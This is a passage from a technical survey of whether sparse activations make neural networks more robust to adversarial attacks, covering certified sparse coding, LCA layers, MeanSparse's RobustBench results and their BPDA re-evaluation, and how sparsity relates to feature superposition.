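Now let an attacker add a perturbation $e$ with an $\ell_2$ length of at most $\epsilon$. This shifts an atom's correlation with the residual in two ways. The perturbation itself contributes at most $\epsilon$, because the atom has length 1. The solver also changes its reconstruction $Dz$ in response, and Sulam and colleagues prove that the reconstruction never moves further than the image did, whatever the dictionary. That adds at most another $\epsilon$. If

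$$\tau_s(x) > 2\epsilon,$$

none of the $p-s$ atoms with enough room can reach $\lambda$, and all of them stay out of the code.

The remaining $s$ atoms may still enter or leave. If $s$ equals the number of active atoms, no new atom can join, though an active one may drop out. If $s$ is larger, the support can change, but only within a known group of atoms. Swaps in the support let attackers change k-WTA's output by whole values, and a positive gap limits these swaps if the attack is small enough.

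### The certificate and its assumptions

A stable group of candidate atoms is not enough, because coefficients within the group can still move a long way if the atoms nearly cancel. Sulam and colleagues therefore assume a restricted isometry property. For some constant $\eta_s < 1$, every code $z$ with at most $s$ non-zero entries must satisfy

$$(1-\eta_s)\|z\|_2^2 \le \|Dz\|_2^2 \le (1+\eta_s)\|z\|_2^2.$$

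The left-hand inequality rules out combinations that cancel completely. Together with the gap, it implies that the code can move by at most $\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\eta_s}$. For two atoms, $\eta_2$ is their overlap, so this is the same factor as in the previous example.

Let $\rho(x)$ be the classifier's margin, the lead of the correct class's score over the next highest, and let $c_W$ be the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. The theorem guarantees that the predicted label stays the same for every perturbation of length up to

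$$\min\left\{\frac{\tau_s(x)}{2},\; \frac{\rho(x)\sqrt{1-\eta_s}}{c_W}\right\}.$$

The first limit keeps unwanted atoms out, and the second keeps the change in the scores below the margin. The guarantee holds for any $s$, so one can compute the limit for each value and use the largest.

In the two-atom example, suppose one class's score is the coefficient of atom 1 and the other's is the coefficient of atom 2. The margin is 0.90 and $c_W$ is $\sqrt{2}$. With $s = 1$, the gap limits the radius to 0.025. If we let both atoms be active, there is no atom to keep out, so only the second limit applies and the radius is 0.45. The shortest perturbation that changes the answer has length 0.5. Requiring a fixed support can therefore make the radius far too small, and it is better to let the support change as long as the atoms involved are not too similar.

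The guarantee is much weaker for a realistic dictionary, because packing more atoms into the same space forces them to overlap more. The exact $\eta_s$ is usually intractable to compute, so Sulam and colleagues replace it with an upper bound, the largest total overlap between one atom and any $s-1$ others. This total must stay below 1. The dictionary in the quantized front end has 500 atoms in 48 dimensions, so the largest overlap between two atoms is at least 0.14 even if the atoms are spread as evenly as possible. The total then exceeds 1 by the time $s$ reaches nine, so the computable certificate could not cover a code with 15 active atoms.

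The paper also bounds how much the loss under attack can differ between training images and new ones if every training image has a gap of more than $2\epsilon$. But for a dictionary of 256 atoms and all 60,000 MNIST training images, the leading term of the bound exceeds the largest possible loss, so the bound is too loose to be informative.

### Certified accuracy and the size of the radius

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. It is a lower bound on the model's true robust accuracy, whereas the robust accuracies reported for the earlier defenses were upper bounds. No attack can change the label within the certified radius, regardless of what the attacker knows or how many restarts the attack uses, because the proof covers every perturbation there, including those that gradient-based attacks would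 miss.

The proof assumes that the solver reaches the exact minimum, but a solver run for a fixed number of iterations may not reach it. Sulam and colleagues used 25 iterations of a faster version of ISTA during training. At test time, they used the solver only to find the support, then computed the coefficients exactly with a formula.

Sulam and colleagues first checked the certificate on artificial data, with 120 atoms in 100 dimensions and a largest overlap of 0.054 between any two atoms. PGD changed no labels within the certified radius. They call the bound somewhat loose, meaning the classifier withstood larger perturbations than the bound guarantees.

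Sulam and colleagues compared their sparse coding method on MNIST with randomized smoothing, a general way of certifying a classifier. Smoothing classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. If that answer is common enough, smoothing gives a radius around the image within which it is very likely to stay the most common. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy, and each noise level needs its own smoothed model. Sulam and colleagues plotted certified accuracy against the radius for 200 test digits and describe the two methods as comparable. With so few images, a difference of a few percentage points could be chance.

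The sparse-coding certificate is deterministic and takes little compute, while the guarantee from smoothing had a 0.01% chance of being wrong and needed many runs of the model. But smoothing works with any classifier, whereas this certificate applies only to a linear classifier on top of an exact sparse code.

The certificate's radius is small. The gap cannot exceed $\lambda$, so the radius cannot exceed $\lambda/2$ as long as the classifier has to keep any atoms out of the code. The two MNIST models used $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.3$, which limits the radius to 0.10 and 0.15, and for most images it will be smaller. The theory allows images of length at most 1, and at that length the limits are 10% and 15% of the image's length. By comparison, the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2 in the tests of the wavelet front end allows changes of length 5.6, about 60% of the length of a typical MNIST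 digit. A larger $\lambda$ raises the limit but leaves fewer atoms in the code, and eventually none.

The MNIST test also made it easy to keep the overlap between atoms low. The dictionary had 256 atoms for 784 pixels, so all the atoms could in principle be orthogonal, and an extra term in the training loss pushed them toward orthogonality. The result therefore shows little about what one could certify for a layer with far more features than dimensions. Sulam and colleagues also found positive gaps on CIFAR-10, but reported certified accuracy only for MNIST.

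*Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (Muthukumar and Sulam, 2022) extended the approach to other models, including ordinary ReLU networks. A ReLU unit whose input is far below zero cannot switch on under a small perturbation, so leaving such units out of the calculation gives a tighter bound on how much the output can change. In typical settings, this bound was two to three times better than one that must hold for every possible input. Restricting the bound to smaller perturbations can tighten it further, because more units are then certain to stay off.

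### Transferred images

Most early tests of networks with lateral competition used adversarial images made for a different network. Springer, Strauss and colleagues (2018), in *Classifiers Based on Deep Sparse Coding Architectures are Robust*, used several layers of sparse coding, each with feedback from the layer above. The model had to distinguish photographs of the actress Halle Berry from photographs of other people, with 150 test images. They made adversarial images for a DenseNet and tested them on four other convolutional networks and the sparse coding model.

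The four convolutional networks lost much of their accuracy, while the sparse coding model lost almost none. Springer and colleagues also measured how far the last hidden layer moved, relative to the normal spread of its activations. It moved 0.05 for sparse coding, compared with 0.44 for a ResNet, 0.59 for a VGG and 0.68 for a MobileNet. It moved only 0.08 for an Inception network, which still lost accuracy, so a small shift in the hidden layer does not guarantee a stable prediction.

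The comparison also favoured sparse coding because the DenseNet and the four convolutional networks all started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, while the sparse coding model did not. Adversarial images transfer best between similar networks, so part of the difference may come from this shared pretraining rather than from competition between features.

Springer and colleagues did not run a direct gradient attack because they found the model's gradient hard to obtain. They instead estimated the gradient by changing one pixel at a time, and images made with this estimate fooled the model. They acknowledge this and claim only that attacks made for other networks fail to transfer. This helps against an attacker with no access to the model, but it is not evidence of white-box robustness.

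### Attacks through the iterations

An attacker with full access can treat each iteration of the solver as a network layer and backpropagate through all of them. Each iteration consists of a multiplication, a subtraction and a threshold function with a usable gradient, so the attacker doesn't need to replace any step with an approximation.

*Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* (Paiton, Frye and colleagues, 2020) gives a geometric reason to expect some protection. In an ordinary layer, a unit's response does not change when the image moves at right angles to the unit's weights, so an attacker can raise the response by adding a little of the weight pattern, however poorly the rest of the image matches it. With competition, other units suppress the response when they account for the image better. To activate the unit, the attacker has to make the image look more like the pattern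 the unit detects, which should take a larger and more visible change.

Paiton and colleagues tested this by replacing the first layer of small networks with an LCA layer. They matched the networks with and without LCA on number of trainable weights, accuracy, and the reliability of their confidence scores. The attack followed the gradient toward a randomly chosen wrong label and stopped when the network was 90% confident in that label. The attack could change the input by any amount, and they measured the size of the change when it stopped.

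Fooling the LCA networks took larger changes in all but one case. On MNIST, the altered digits also looked more like the wrong label, as expected from the geometric argument. The advantage was smaller on grayscale CIFAR-10 images and with deeper classifiers. Paiton and colleagues had expected this, because a single competitive layer constrains the attacker less when the classifier above it is more complex.

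However, the attack always succeeded eventually, so the experiment does not give a robust accuracy. It also did not search for the smallest successful change. A longer path to the wrong label may mean that no short one exists, or only that this attack did not find one.

*LCANets* (2022) puts an LCA layer in front of standard convolutional networks and reports the first adversarial attacks with full knowledge of such a layer. In presenting *LCANets*, Teti lists the study by Paiton and colleagues among earlier work in which attackers knew little or nothing about the sparse layer. That seems too harsh, because Paiton and colleagues describe an attack on the LCA network itself. But their attack had no fixed budget, so it was not the usual white-box test.

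On UCF-101, a set of video clips of human actions, the networks were competitive with other robust models under a black-box attack, but they were not robust to PGD when the attacker had full knowledge of them. *LCANets* concludes that, contrary to earlier hypotheses, sparse coding layers are "not very robust to white-box attacks". This would be expected if competition removes interference but leaves the gradient useful to the attacker. The attacker can still change the active coefficients, and the convolutional network behind them remains as vulnerable as before.

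LCA layers helped against ordinary image corruption. They also made adversarially trained networks more robust on CIFAR-10, which is more promising, but k-WTA had seemed to do the same until someone attacked it properly. Competition in LCA produces no jumps, unlike in k-WTA, so the gain is less likely to come from gradient masking. The combination of LCA and adversarial training still needs an independent attack to test it.

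*LCANets++* (2023) moved from images to audio and placed LCA layers at several points in the network. It reports that this design misclassifies fewer inputs on perturbed test sets and under attack.

*Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (2021) solves for the codes of all layers together instead of one layer at a time, so that errors do not build up across layers. It reports better robustness on CIFAR-10 than layer-by-layer sparse coding.

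Other researchers have attacked the solver rather than a classifier that uses its output. Engineers often speed up ISTA by running only a few iterations and learning the matrices and thresholds from data. *Adversarial Attacks On Deep Unfolded Networks For Sparse Coding* (2020) found existing defenses useless for such networks and introduced an attack that removes a chosen entry from the sparse code. *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers* (2025) found that a learned version with five iterations was more sensitive to attack than ordinary ISTA. Adversarial training made the learned version more robust but slightly worse on clean inputs. Sulam and colleagues' certificate does not cover these shortened solvers because they do not compute the exact minimum.

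Some recent work uses competition for other purposes. *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Sparse Coding Architectures* (2024) uses LCA layers to protect privacy by discarding details that would help an attacker reconstruct the training data. *ConwayNet* (2026) tests another form of lateral inhibition on noise and on bright squares pasted at random in MNIST digits. With squares of 10 by 10 pixels, 17.0% of the correct predictions changed, compared with 21.3% without inhibition. Because the squares were not chosen to fool the network, this tests resistance to clutter rather than to attack. The benefit under noise also depended on how long the networks trained. In one comparison, further training kept making the plain network more robust, but not the one with inhibition.

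## Sparsifying the features of an adversarially trained network

k-WTA undid nearly all the robustness of adversarial training, probably because its jumps kept the training attack from finding adversarial examples. MeanSparse avoids that problem by adding sparsity only after training. Sajjad Amini, Mohammadreza Teymoorianfard, Shiqing Ma and Amir Houmansadr introduced it in 2024. They take a network that is already adversarially trained and insert an operation that removes small variations in its features. Training used the network's ordinary gradients, so most of the robustness it produced should survive whatever the new operation does. The open question is whether the operation adds any.

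### Replacing small deviations with the mean

MeanSparse uses the training images to compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each channel in a convolutional layer, and keeps both fixed afterwards. When the network classifies an image, each value $a$ in the channel becomes

$$M(a) = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le T, \\ a & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad T = \alpha\sigma.$$

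The operation runs in series with the network's activation functions. A larger $\alpha$ replaces more values and eventually lowers clean accuracy, so the designers choose $\alpha$ by testing a range of settings on the finished network. If a channel's values are normally distributed, an $\alpha$ of 0.25 replaces about 20% of them.

The formula follows from a penalty on the number of values that differ from their mean. Write $z = a - \mu$ for a value's deviation, and look for a replacement $w$ that minimises

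$$\tfrac{1}{2}(z-w)^2 + \gamma\,\|w\|_0,$$

where $\|w\|_0$ is 1 if $w$ is non-zero and 0 otherwise. Keeping the deviation as it is costs $\gamma$, while setting it to zero costs $z^2/2$. Zero is therefore the cheaper choice whenever $|z| \le \sqrt{2\gamma}$, which gives the threshold $T$. Unlike the penalty in sparse coding, this one leaves the surviving values unchanged. That suits a network whose later layers expect the original values, but it makes the output jump by $T$ at the threshold.

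"Sparse" here describes the units' deviations from their means, so a layer can have all its units active and still count as sparse if many of them are exactly at their mean.

The argument for the defense is that variations this small contribute little to the classification but give an attacker room to work in. Take a channel with a mean and a standard deviation of 0.40 and an $\alpha$ of 0.25, so that $T$ is 0.10, and suppose an attack raises every value by 0.04:

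| Clean value | Clean output | Attacked value | Attacked output | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.60 | +0.04 |
| 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.52 | +0.12 |
| 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.40 | +0.13 |

In the first row, the operation removes the perturbation completely. In the last two rows, it makes the perturbation about three times as large because the value crosses a threshold.

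### The reported gains

The designers applied MeanSparse to some of the most robust networks available and measured the results with AutoAttack. Their code repository, SPIN-UMass' *MeanSparse*, lists eight models. The budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes), except for one $\ell_2$ model with a budget of 0.5, and 4/255 for ImageNet:

| Data and base network | Clean, base | Clean, MeanSparse | AutoAttack, base | AutoAttack, MeanSparse |
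|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 93.63% | 73.71% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 93.27% | 71.07% | 72.78% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 93.26% | 93.18% | 70.69% | 71.41% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 95.49% | 84.97% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 75.17% | 42.67% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 78.92% | 78.86% | 59.56% | 62.12% |
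| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 78.02% | 77.96% | 58.48% | 59.64% |
| ImageNet, RaWideResNet | 73.58% | 73.28% | 48.94% | 52.98% |

The gains range from 0.7 to 4.0 percentage points, and clean accuracy falls by at most 0.3 points. That would be a good result for a change that needs no retraining, since improving on the best networks is slow and takes a lot of computation. The base network in the first row, for example, was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images.

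In August 2024 Teymoorianfard, posting as mrteymoorian (2024), submitted five of the models to RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defenses by robust accuracy. Teymoorianfard claimed new records for CIFAR-10 under both norms, for CIFAR-100 and for ImageNet, and listed AutoAttack as the evaluation method for every model.

Even if these scores are accurate, they come almost entirely from adversarial training. The base network accounts for 73.71 of the 75.28 points in the first row, or 98%. In the last row, where MeanSparse did best, it accounts for 92%. A WideResNet-28-10 without adversarial training has 0.0% robust accuracy on RobustBench, though it classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly.

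All eight base networks were adversarially trained, so the results don't show what MeanSparse does without adversarial training. There is some reason to expect it would do little, because it can absorb only shifts that are small compared with a channel's normal spread, and adversarial training keeps such shifts small. In the tests by Springer and colleagues, transferred images moved an ordinary ResNet's last hidden layer by 0.44 of its normal spread. Shifts of that size would carry most values across a threshold set at a quarter of a standard deviation, and a direct attack would probably cause larger shifts.

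### How much of a perturbation gets through?

The derivative of $M$ is zero inside the flat region around the mean and 1 outside it. An attack that differentiates the network in the usual way therefore gets no gradient signal from any value near its mean, even if a small change would move that value past the threshold. PGD likewise got no gradient signal from the losing units in k-WTA.

The size of the hidden effect is easy to estimate for a single layer. Suppose an attacker pushes many values in a channel by the same small amount. Let $p$ be the density of the deviations $z$, and assume that it is symmetric around zero. The average output then moves by the following fraction of the push:

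$$1 - P(|z| \le T) + 2T\,p(T).$$

The first two terms are the share of values outside the flat region, where the push passes through unchanged. The last term comes from the few values that cross a threshold and jump by $T$.

For a bell curve and a threshold of a quarter of a standard deviation, the first two terms come to 0.80 and the last to 0.19. So about 99.6% of the push gets through on average, but the ordinary gradient accounts for only 80% of it. The operation replaces many small changes with a few large ones that add up to nearly the same total. It reduces the average push only if the values are bunched more tightly around the mean than in a bell curve. With a double exponential distribution, which has a sharp peak at the mean, 95% gets through and the gradient accounts for 70%.

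This is a rough calculation for one layer, and a real attacker pushes different values in different directions. Still, it suggests that much of the apparent gain under AutoAttack could come from the missing part of the gradient. As in SAP, the remaining terms grow to make up for the missing ones.

The calculation also suggests an obvious attack, which is BPDA with the identity as the stand-in for $M$. The identity is a good approximation because $M(a)$ never differs from $a$ by more than $T$, and the jumps at the two ends of the flat region add up to exactly the rise that the operation removed. MeanSparse is easier to approximate than k-WTA because each output depends only on its own input, not on the values of other units.

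### The re-evaluation with BPDA

RobustBench lists two figures for each defense, its accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy found by any attack. For MeanSparse on CIFAR-10, the lower figures come from both versions of AutoAttack's automatic PGD, combined with BPDA. RobustBench used the same combination for CIFAR-100. The leaderboard's model list, in *RobustBench* by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes the best known accuracy for three more models, but the attack isn't named there. It was presumably the same.

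| Data and base network | Base model | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, WideResNet-70-16 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 58.48% | 59.64% | 58.22% |

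All six MeanSparse models are slightly less robust than the networks they were meant to improve. (The second row is for an earlier version of that model, before the designers raised its AutoAttack score to 72.78%.) On both the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards in April 2026, the best MeanSparse model ranked second, behind its own base model.

The additional attack that the MeanSparse models faced is unlikely to explain much of why they score lower. Several ordinary adversarially trained networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard also have a second evaluation with more attacks than AutoAttack alone, and it lowered their scores by at most 0.13 points, compared with between 1.4 and 3.2 points for the MeanSparse models. BPDA would make no difference to the base models, because they contain no MeanSparse operation to approximate.

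The loss relative to the base model is clearest for RaWideResNet, at 2.1 points, or about 213 of the 10,000 test images. The jumps may cause this loss, since they enlarge some perturbations, as in the last two rows of the worked example. The other gaps are between 0.3 and 0.6 points. On ImageNet, the gap for ConvNeXt-L is only 13 of RobustBench's 5,000 images, so it is safer to say that MeanSparse made no difference there.

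The CIFAR-10 model based on WideResNet-70-16 and the ImageNet model based on RaWideResNet are in the designers' table but have no published result with BPDA. The RaWideResNet model had the largest gain of all, four points. The other two ImageNet models lost their whole gain and a little more under BPDA, so the RaWideResNet model's 52.98% is probably too high as well, though it may be an exception.

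### Why AutoAttack did not catch it

Square Attack had exposed the masking in k-WTA, but it was too weak to help against MeanSparse. On the network by Mądry and colleagues, it left accuracy nine points higher than the full suite did. It can therefore reveal masking that inflates measured accuracy by tens of points, but it will usually miss an error of two or three points.

The leaderboard's other safeguards also did not catch the problem. Croce and colleagues accept only defenses that have non-zero gradients in general, contain no randomness and do not run an optimization loop, because defenses that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder. MeanSparse follows all three rules, including the first, because its gradient is zero for only some of the values in a layer. The leaderboard also flags entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable, including k-WTA, whose best known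 accuracy there is now 7.40%, but it does not flag MeanSparse.

A simpler test would have been to attack the base model and give the resulting images to the MeanSparse version. The two share their weights, so many of these images should fool both. If every AutoAttack image that fooled the base network also fooled the MeanSparse version, accuracy on CIFAR-10 could not exceed 73.71%. No such result appears to have been published for MeanSparse, but the leaderboard has one for a similar case. Stable Neural ODE (2021) adds a block to an adversarially trained network whose robust accuracy is 66.56%. The combination scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Adding images transferred from the base network lowered this to 64.20%, again below the base. BPDA with the identity is closely related to such a transfer attack, but it also lets the attacker see how the real defense responds at every step.

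The errors in these cases are a few points because the underlying networks are robust. Boytsov (2025) shows that a high AutoAttack score can also be almost entirely false. He trained classifiers with a front end that shrinks the gradient, using several architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Square Attack partly overcame this gradient masking, but it failed against simple randomized ensembles of the models. By his estimate, these ensembles nearly match the best known AutoAttack scores, yet they have almost no accuracy under adaptive attacks. Adversarially training the network behind the front end strengthened the false appearance of robustness. So if adding a component to an adversarially trained network raises its AutoAttack accuracy, that is weak evidence that the component makes the network more robust, even when the base model's own score is sound.

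## What sparse activations do and do not do to feature interference

The defenses described so far all keep a few values and discard or flatten the rest, but they hinder an attacker in different ways. A defense can change the gradient the attacker computes, the subspace of perturbations that reaches the classifier, which values are nonzero (the support), or the overlaps between feature directions. Superposition concerns these overlaps, which very few of the defenses were designed to change.

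### What each operation changes

k-WTA and stochastic activation pruning (SAP) mainly change the gradient, and so does MeanSparse. The SPIN-UMass group concedes that MeanSparse masks gradients, but reports that the gains also appeared under black-box attacks and shrank only slightly under the group's own adaptive attack. The later attacks with BPDA removed the whole gain. The group also found that MeanSparse does not make ordinarily trained networks more robust.

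The wavelet and Fourier filters change the subspace, which discards part of the perturbation whatever gradient the attacker uses. But they keep the input components the classifier relies on, so perturbations there survive. The learned dictionary similarly removes small changes by rounding. Its true gradient is also zero almost everywhere, so its 37.3% accuracy may come partly from removing perturbations and partly from making them harder for a gradient-based attacker to find.

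In all these defenses the support depends on the input, so a perturbation can change it. Only the exact sparse code of Sulam and colleagues has a computable limit on such changes. It is also the clearest attempt to address the overlaps themselves, because the code subtracts interference between atoms and the training pushed the atoms toward orthogonality. Layers that use the locally competitive algorithm (LCA) also subtract interference, but they have no proof of robustness.

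SAP and MeanSparse cannot have reduced superposition, because they were added to trained networks without changing the weights, and so the feature directions stayed the same.

The CIFAR-10 figures in the table are for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031, and "designers" marks attacks that only the defense's designers have published.

| Operation | Claimed benefit | Strongest attack known | Outcome |
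|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the largest wavelet coefficients | Less of the perturbation reaches the classifier | PGD through the filter, 100 restarts (designers) | Not independently tested: 61.0% on MNIST at 0.2 |
| Recover the image with a sparse Fourier transform | Changed pixels drop out | ℓ0 attack through the filter | Broken: a median of 14.8 changed pixels, about the same as with no defense |
| Stochastic activation pruning | The attacker cannot predict the active units | BPDA with the unpruned network's gradient | Broken: 0.1% on CIFAR-10 |
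| Stochastic local winner-takes-all | Random winners obstruct the attack | Automatic PGD with averaged gradients (designers) | Not independently tested: 79.0% on CIFAR-10 for the widest network |
| k-winners-take-all | The gradient is useless to the attacker | Gradients averaged over noisy copies | Broken: 0.16% on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training |
| Learned dictionary, signs only | Small changes to coefficients disappear | BPDA with 100 restarts (designers) | Not independently tested: 37.3% on CIFAR-10 |
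| Exact sparse code with a linear classifier | No small perturbation changes the answer | None can succeed within the certified radius | Certified, for small ℓ2 radii on MNIST |
| LCA layer before a convolutional network | Competition removes interference | PGD with full knowledge of the layer (designers) | Broken without adversarial training |
| MeanSparse on an adversarially trained network | Small variations in features disappear | Automatic PGD with BPDA | Partly robust: 73.1% on CIFAR-10, against 73.7% for the base network |

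Other researchers have attacked four of these defenses with full knowledge of how they work, and all four lost the benefit their designers had claimed. Selective reporting doesn't explain this, at least for k-WTA and the Fourier filter, because Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defenses before attacking them and reported on every one. They add that some version of these techniques may still improve robustness, but that anyone claiming this needs to support it with a strong adaptive evaluation.

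The 79.0% for stochastic local winner-takes-all needs the most caution because it was measured with AutoAttack, which can badly overstate the accuracy of randomized defenses. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) tested another randomized defense, which does not use sparsity. AutoAttack left it with 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. PGD with 500 steps lowered this to 54.0%, and making the adversarial images on a copy of the defense with a simpler averaging step lowered it to 32.6%. Gradient averaging and other refinements lowered it to about 11%. The tests used only 100 images, but the drop is far too large to be chance.

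### Twenty interfering features and five survivors

In the earlier example, a target feature overlaps 20 others by 0.1 each, and an attacker who raises each of the 20 by 0.05 moves the target's reading by 0.10. Now suppose a sparse layer lets only five of the 20 through.

Let $m$ be the number of surviving features and $c$ their overlap with the target. The largest shift an attacker can cause is

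$$c\,m\,\epsilon_\infty, \qquad c\,\sqrt{m}\,\epsilon_2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad c\,\epsilon_1,$$

depending on whether the budget limits the change to each feature, the Euclidean length of all the changes, or their sum. The original attack used 0.05 per feature, a length of $0.05\sqrt{20} = 0.224$ and a sum of 1.0. Give the attacker the same budgets against the sparse layer.

With a fixed limit per feature, the attacker loses the changes to the other 15 features and cannot make up for them. The shift falls to $5 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.025$, a quarter of what it was. With a fixed $\ell_2$ budget, the attacker can concentrate on the five surviving features and raise each by 0.10, which gives a shift of 0.05. With a fixed $\ell_1$ budget, the attacker can raise each by 0.20, and the shift stays at 0.10, as it would even if only one feature survived.

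These figures assume the budget applies to the features, but a real attacker changes pixels. The layers in between turn a limit on pixels into some other limit on features. If each feature depended on its own pixels, an $\ell_\infty$ budget would work much like a fixed limit per feature. But features in a real network share pixels, and nobody knows which of the three cases comes closest.

The example also assumes that sparsity leaves the overlaps unchanged, but a network trained with few active units might arrange its features differently. If the overlaps doubled to 0.2, the shift under the $\ell_2$ budget would return to 0.10.

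Finally, the attacker must know which features survive to concentrate on them, and the worst case is an attacker who can choose them. The choice matters only when overlaps differ, as real ones do. Suppose that five of the 20 features overlap the target by 0.30 and the other 15 by 0.033. With a limit of 0.05 per feature, an attack on all 20 still shifts the reading by 0.10. If five random features survive, the shift averages 0.025, but an attacker who can make the five strongest survive shifts the reading by 0.075.

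Removing interference helps less if the attacker can also raise the target directly. With a limit per feature, the total shift falls from 0.15 to 0.075, but under the $\ell_2$ budget it falls only from 0.245 to 0.229. Under the $\ell_1$ budget, the best attack changes only the target.

There is some evidence that real attacks spread over many features. Gorton and Lewis counted active features in a ResNet-18 with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns an overcomplete dictionary for another network's activations. In the last group of layers, clean images activated 126 features on average, images attacked with the one-step fast gradient sign method activated 128, and images attacked with PGD activated 351. A defense that prevented the increase under PGD might remove many of the terms in the sum. However, the autoencoder may also need more features simply because attacked images produce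 unusual activations. And k-WTA limits active units, which are not the same as active features.

### The attacker can also change the survivors

A sparse layer picks its survivors by comparing values, and that comparison gives the attacker a second target.

Suppose the weakest of the five surviving features has an activation of 1.00 and overlaps the target by 0.1, while the strongest excluded feature has an activation of 0.98 and overlaps the target by −0.1. If an attacker lowers the first activation by 0.05 and raises the second by 0.05, the second feature replaces the first among the five. The target's reading loses a contribution of 0.10 and gains one of about −0.10, so it falls by about 0.20. That is twice the shift from the attack on all 20 features and eight times the 0.025 left after truncation. In a layer without selection, both features would already have been contributing, and the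 same two changes would have moved the reading by only 0.01.

The swap requires two features that are nearly tied and that affect the target differently. Near ties are common in a wide k-WTA layer, but each swap there replaces only one of thousands of winners.

Mixture-of-experts networks let researchers study selection separately. They divide a layer into several small networks, called experts, and a router runs only the few with the highest scores for each input. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (2022), attacks on ImageNet photographs changed which experts an image classifier used. The classifier was still at least as robust as a comparable dense one, which suggests that the experts the router switches between produce similar outputs. Adversarial training generally made the routing more stable.

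The experts may be more vulnerable than the router. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) measured the two separately on CIFAR-10 and found that the router's robust accuracy stayed above 50% while the experts' fell below 4%. It attributes the difference to the experts being more complex. But protecting one part does not protect the other. *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) sorted attacks by whether they changed the routing, the expert pathways or both. It found that a router made robust by adversarial training did not automatically stay robust when the experts' weights changed.

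k-WTA has no reason to be this forgiving. Nothing in its design makes two units with similar values have similar effects on the next layer.

Selection is also easy to manipulate in sparse autoencoders for language models, many of which keep only the highest-ranking features. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives examples in which changing one word greatly changes a chosen feature's rank. Replacing "bounce" with "estate" in a headline about Google's shares moved one feature from rank 9,715 to rank 9. Replacing "to" with "mycelium" in a headline about Colgate cutting its workforce moved another from rank 4 to rank 1,247. These edits are visible and produce nonsense, so they are not small perturbations in the sense used for images, but they show that an attacker can target a particular feature's rank.

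### Few active units can still carry overlapping features

A layer can have sparse activations without superposition, or superposition without sparse activations, because activation sparsity measures how many units are non-zero on one input, while superposition depends on how many feature directions the layer has to represent.

A layer of four units with two active at a time has six possible pairs of active units. If each pair stands for a feature, the layer represents six features in four dimensions, although half its units are always zero. A feature on units 1 and 2 has the direction $(1,1,0,0)/\sqrt{2}$ and one on units 1 and 3 has the direction $(1,0,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, so their dot product is 0.5. When only the first feature is present, a later layer that reads along the second direction still gets half the first feature's strength. Keeping only the two largest values does not remove this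 interference, because both values belong to the feature that is present.

Conversely, features can share units without interfering. Two features with the directions $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ both use the same two units, but they don't interfere because they are at right angles. Each unit is polysemantic because it responds to two unrelated features. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, a forum post, lists this as one of three ways units can be polysemantic without superposition.

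Sparser input features led to more superposition in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, and *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) finds that polysemantic units are more common when inputs are sparser. Neither result shows what happens when a designer forces the units' activations to be sparse.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained language models in which only one unit could be active at a time. This extreme sparsity eliminated superposition, as they had hoped, but the units were still polysemantic.

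They explain this with a single on-off unit that helps predict which of four equally likely words comes next, when a separate feature indicates each word. If the unit responds to only one feature, the model is certain when that feature is present and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of 0.82. If the unit responds to two features, the model always guesses between two words and the loss is 0.69, so training favours a unit that responds to two features.

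When only one unit in a layer is active, there is no interference between active features for an attacker to add up. But changing which unit wins would replace the layer's entire output, so the choice of unit would matter more than in any k-WTA network tested so far.

Penalties that encourage sparsity can even create polysemantic units. Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, show that a unit can represent several features even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own. Two features may overlap on the same unit by chance at the start of training, and regularization or noise can then strengthen the overlap. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes this regularization as a sparsity penalty.

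### What researchers have measured

*Training for Interpretability*, an undated blog post about a small language model trained on children's stories, reports the measurement closest to k-WTA. One version of the model kept only the top 10% of units in each layer active. A score for how many unrelated contexts each unit responds to fell by about 30%, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 19.8 to 20.5. About 35% of the units never became active on the test data.

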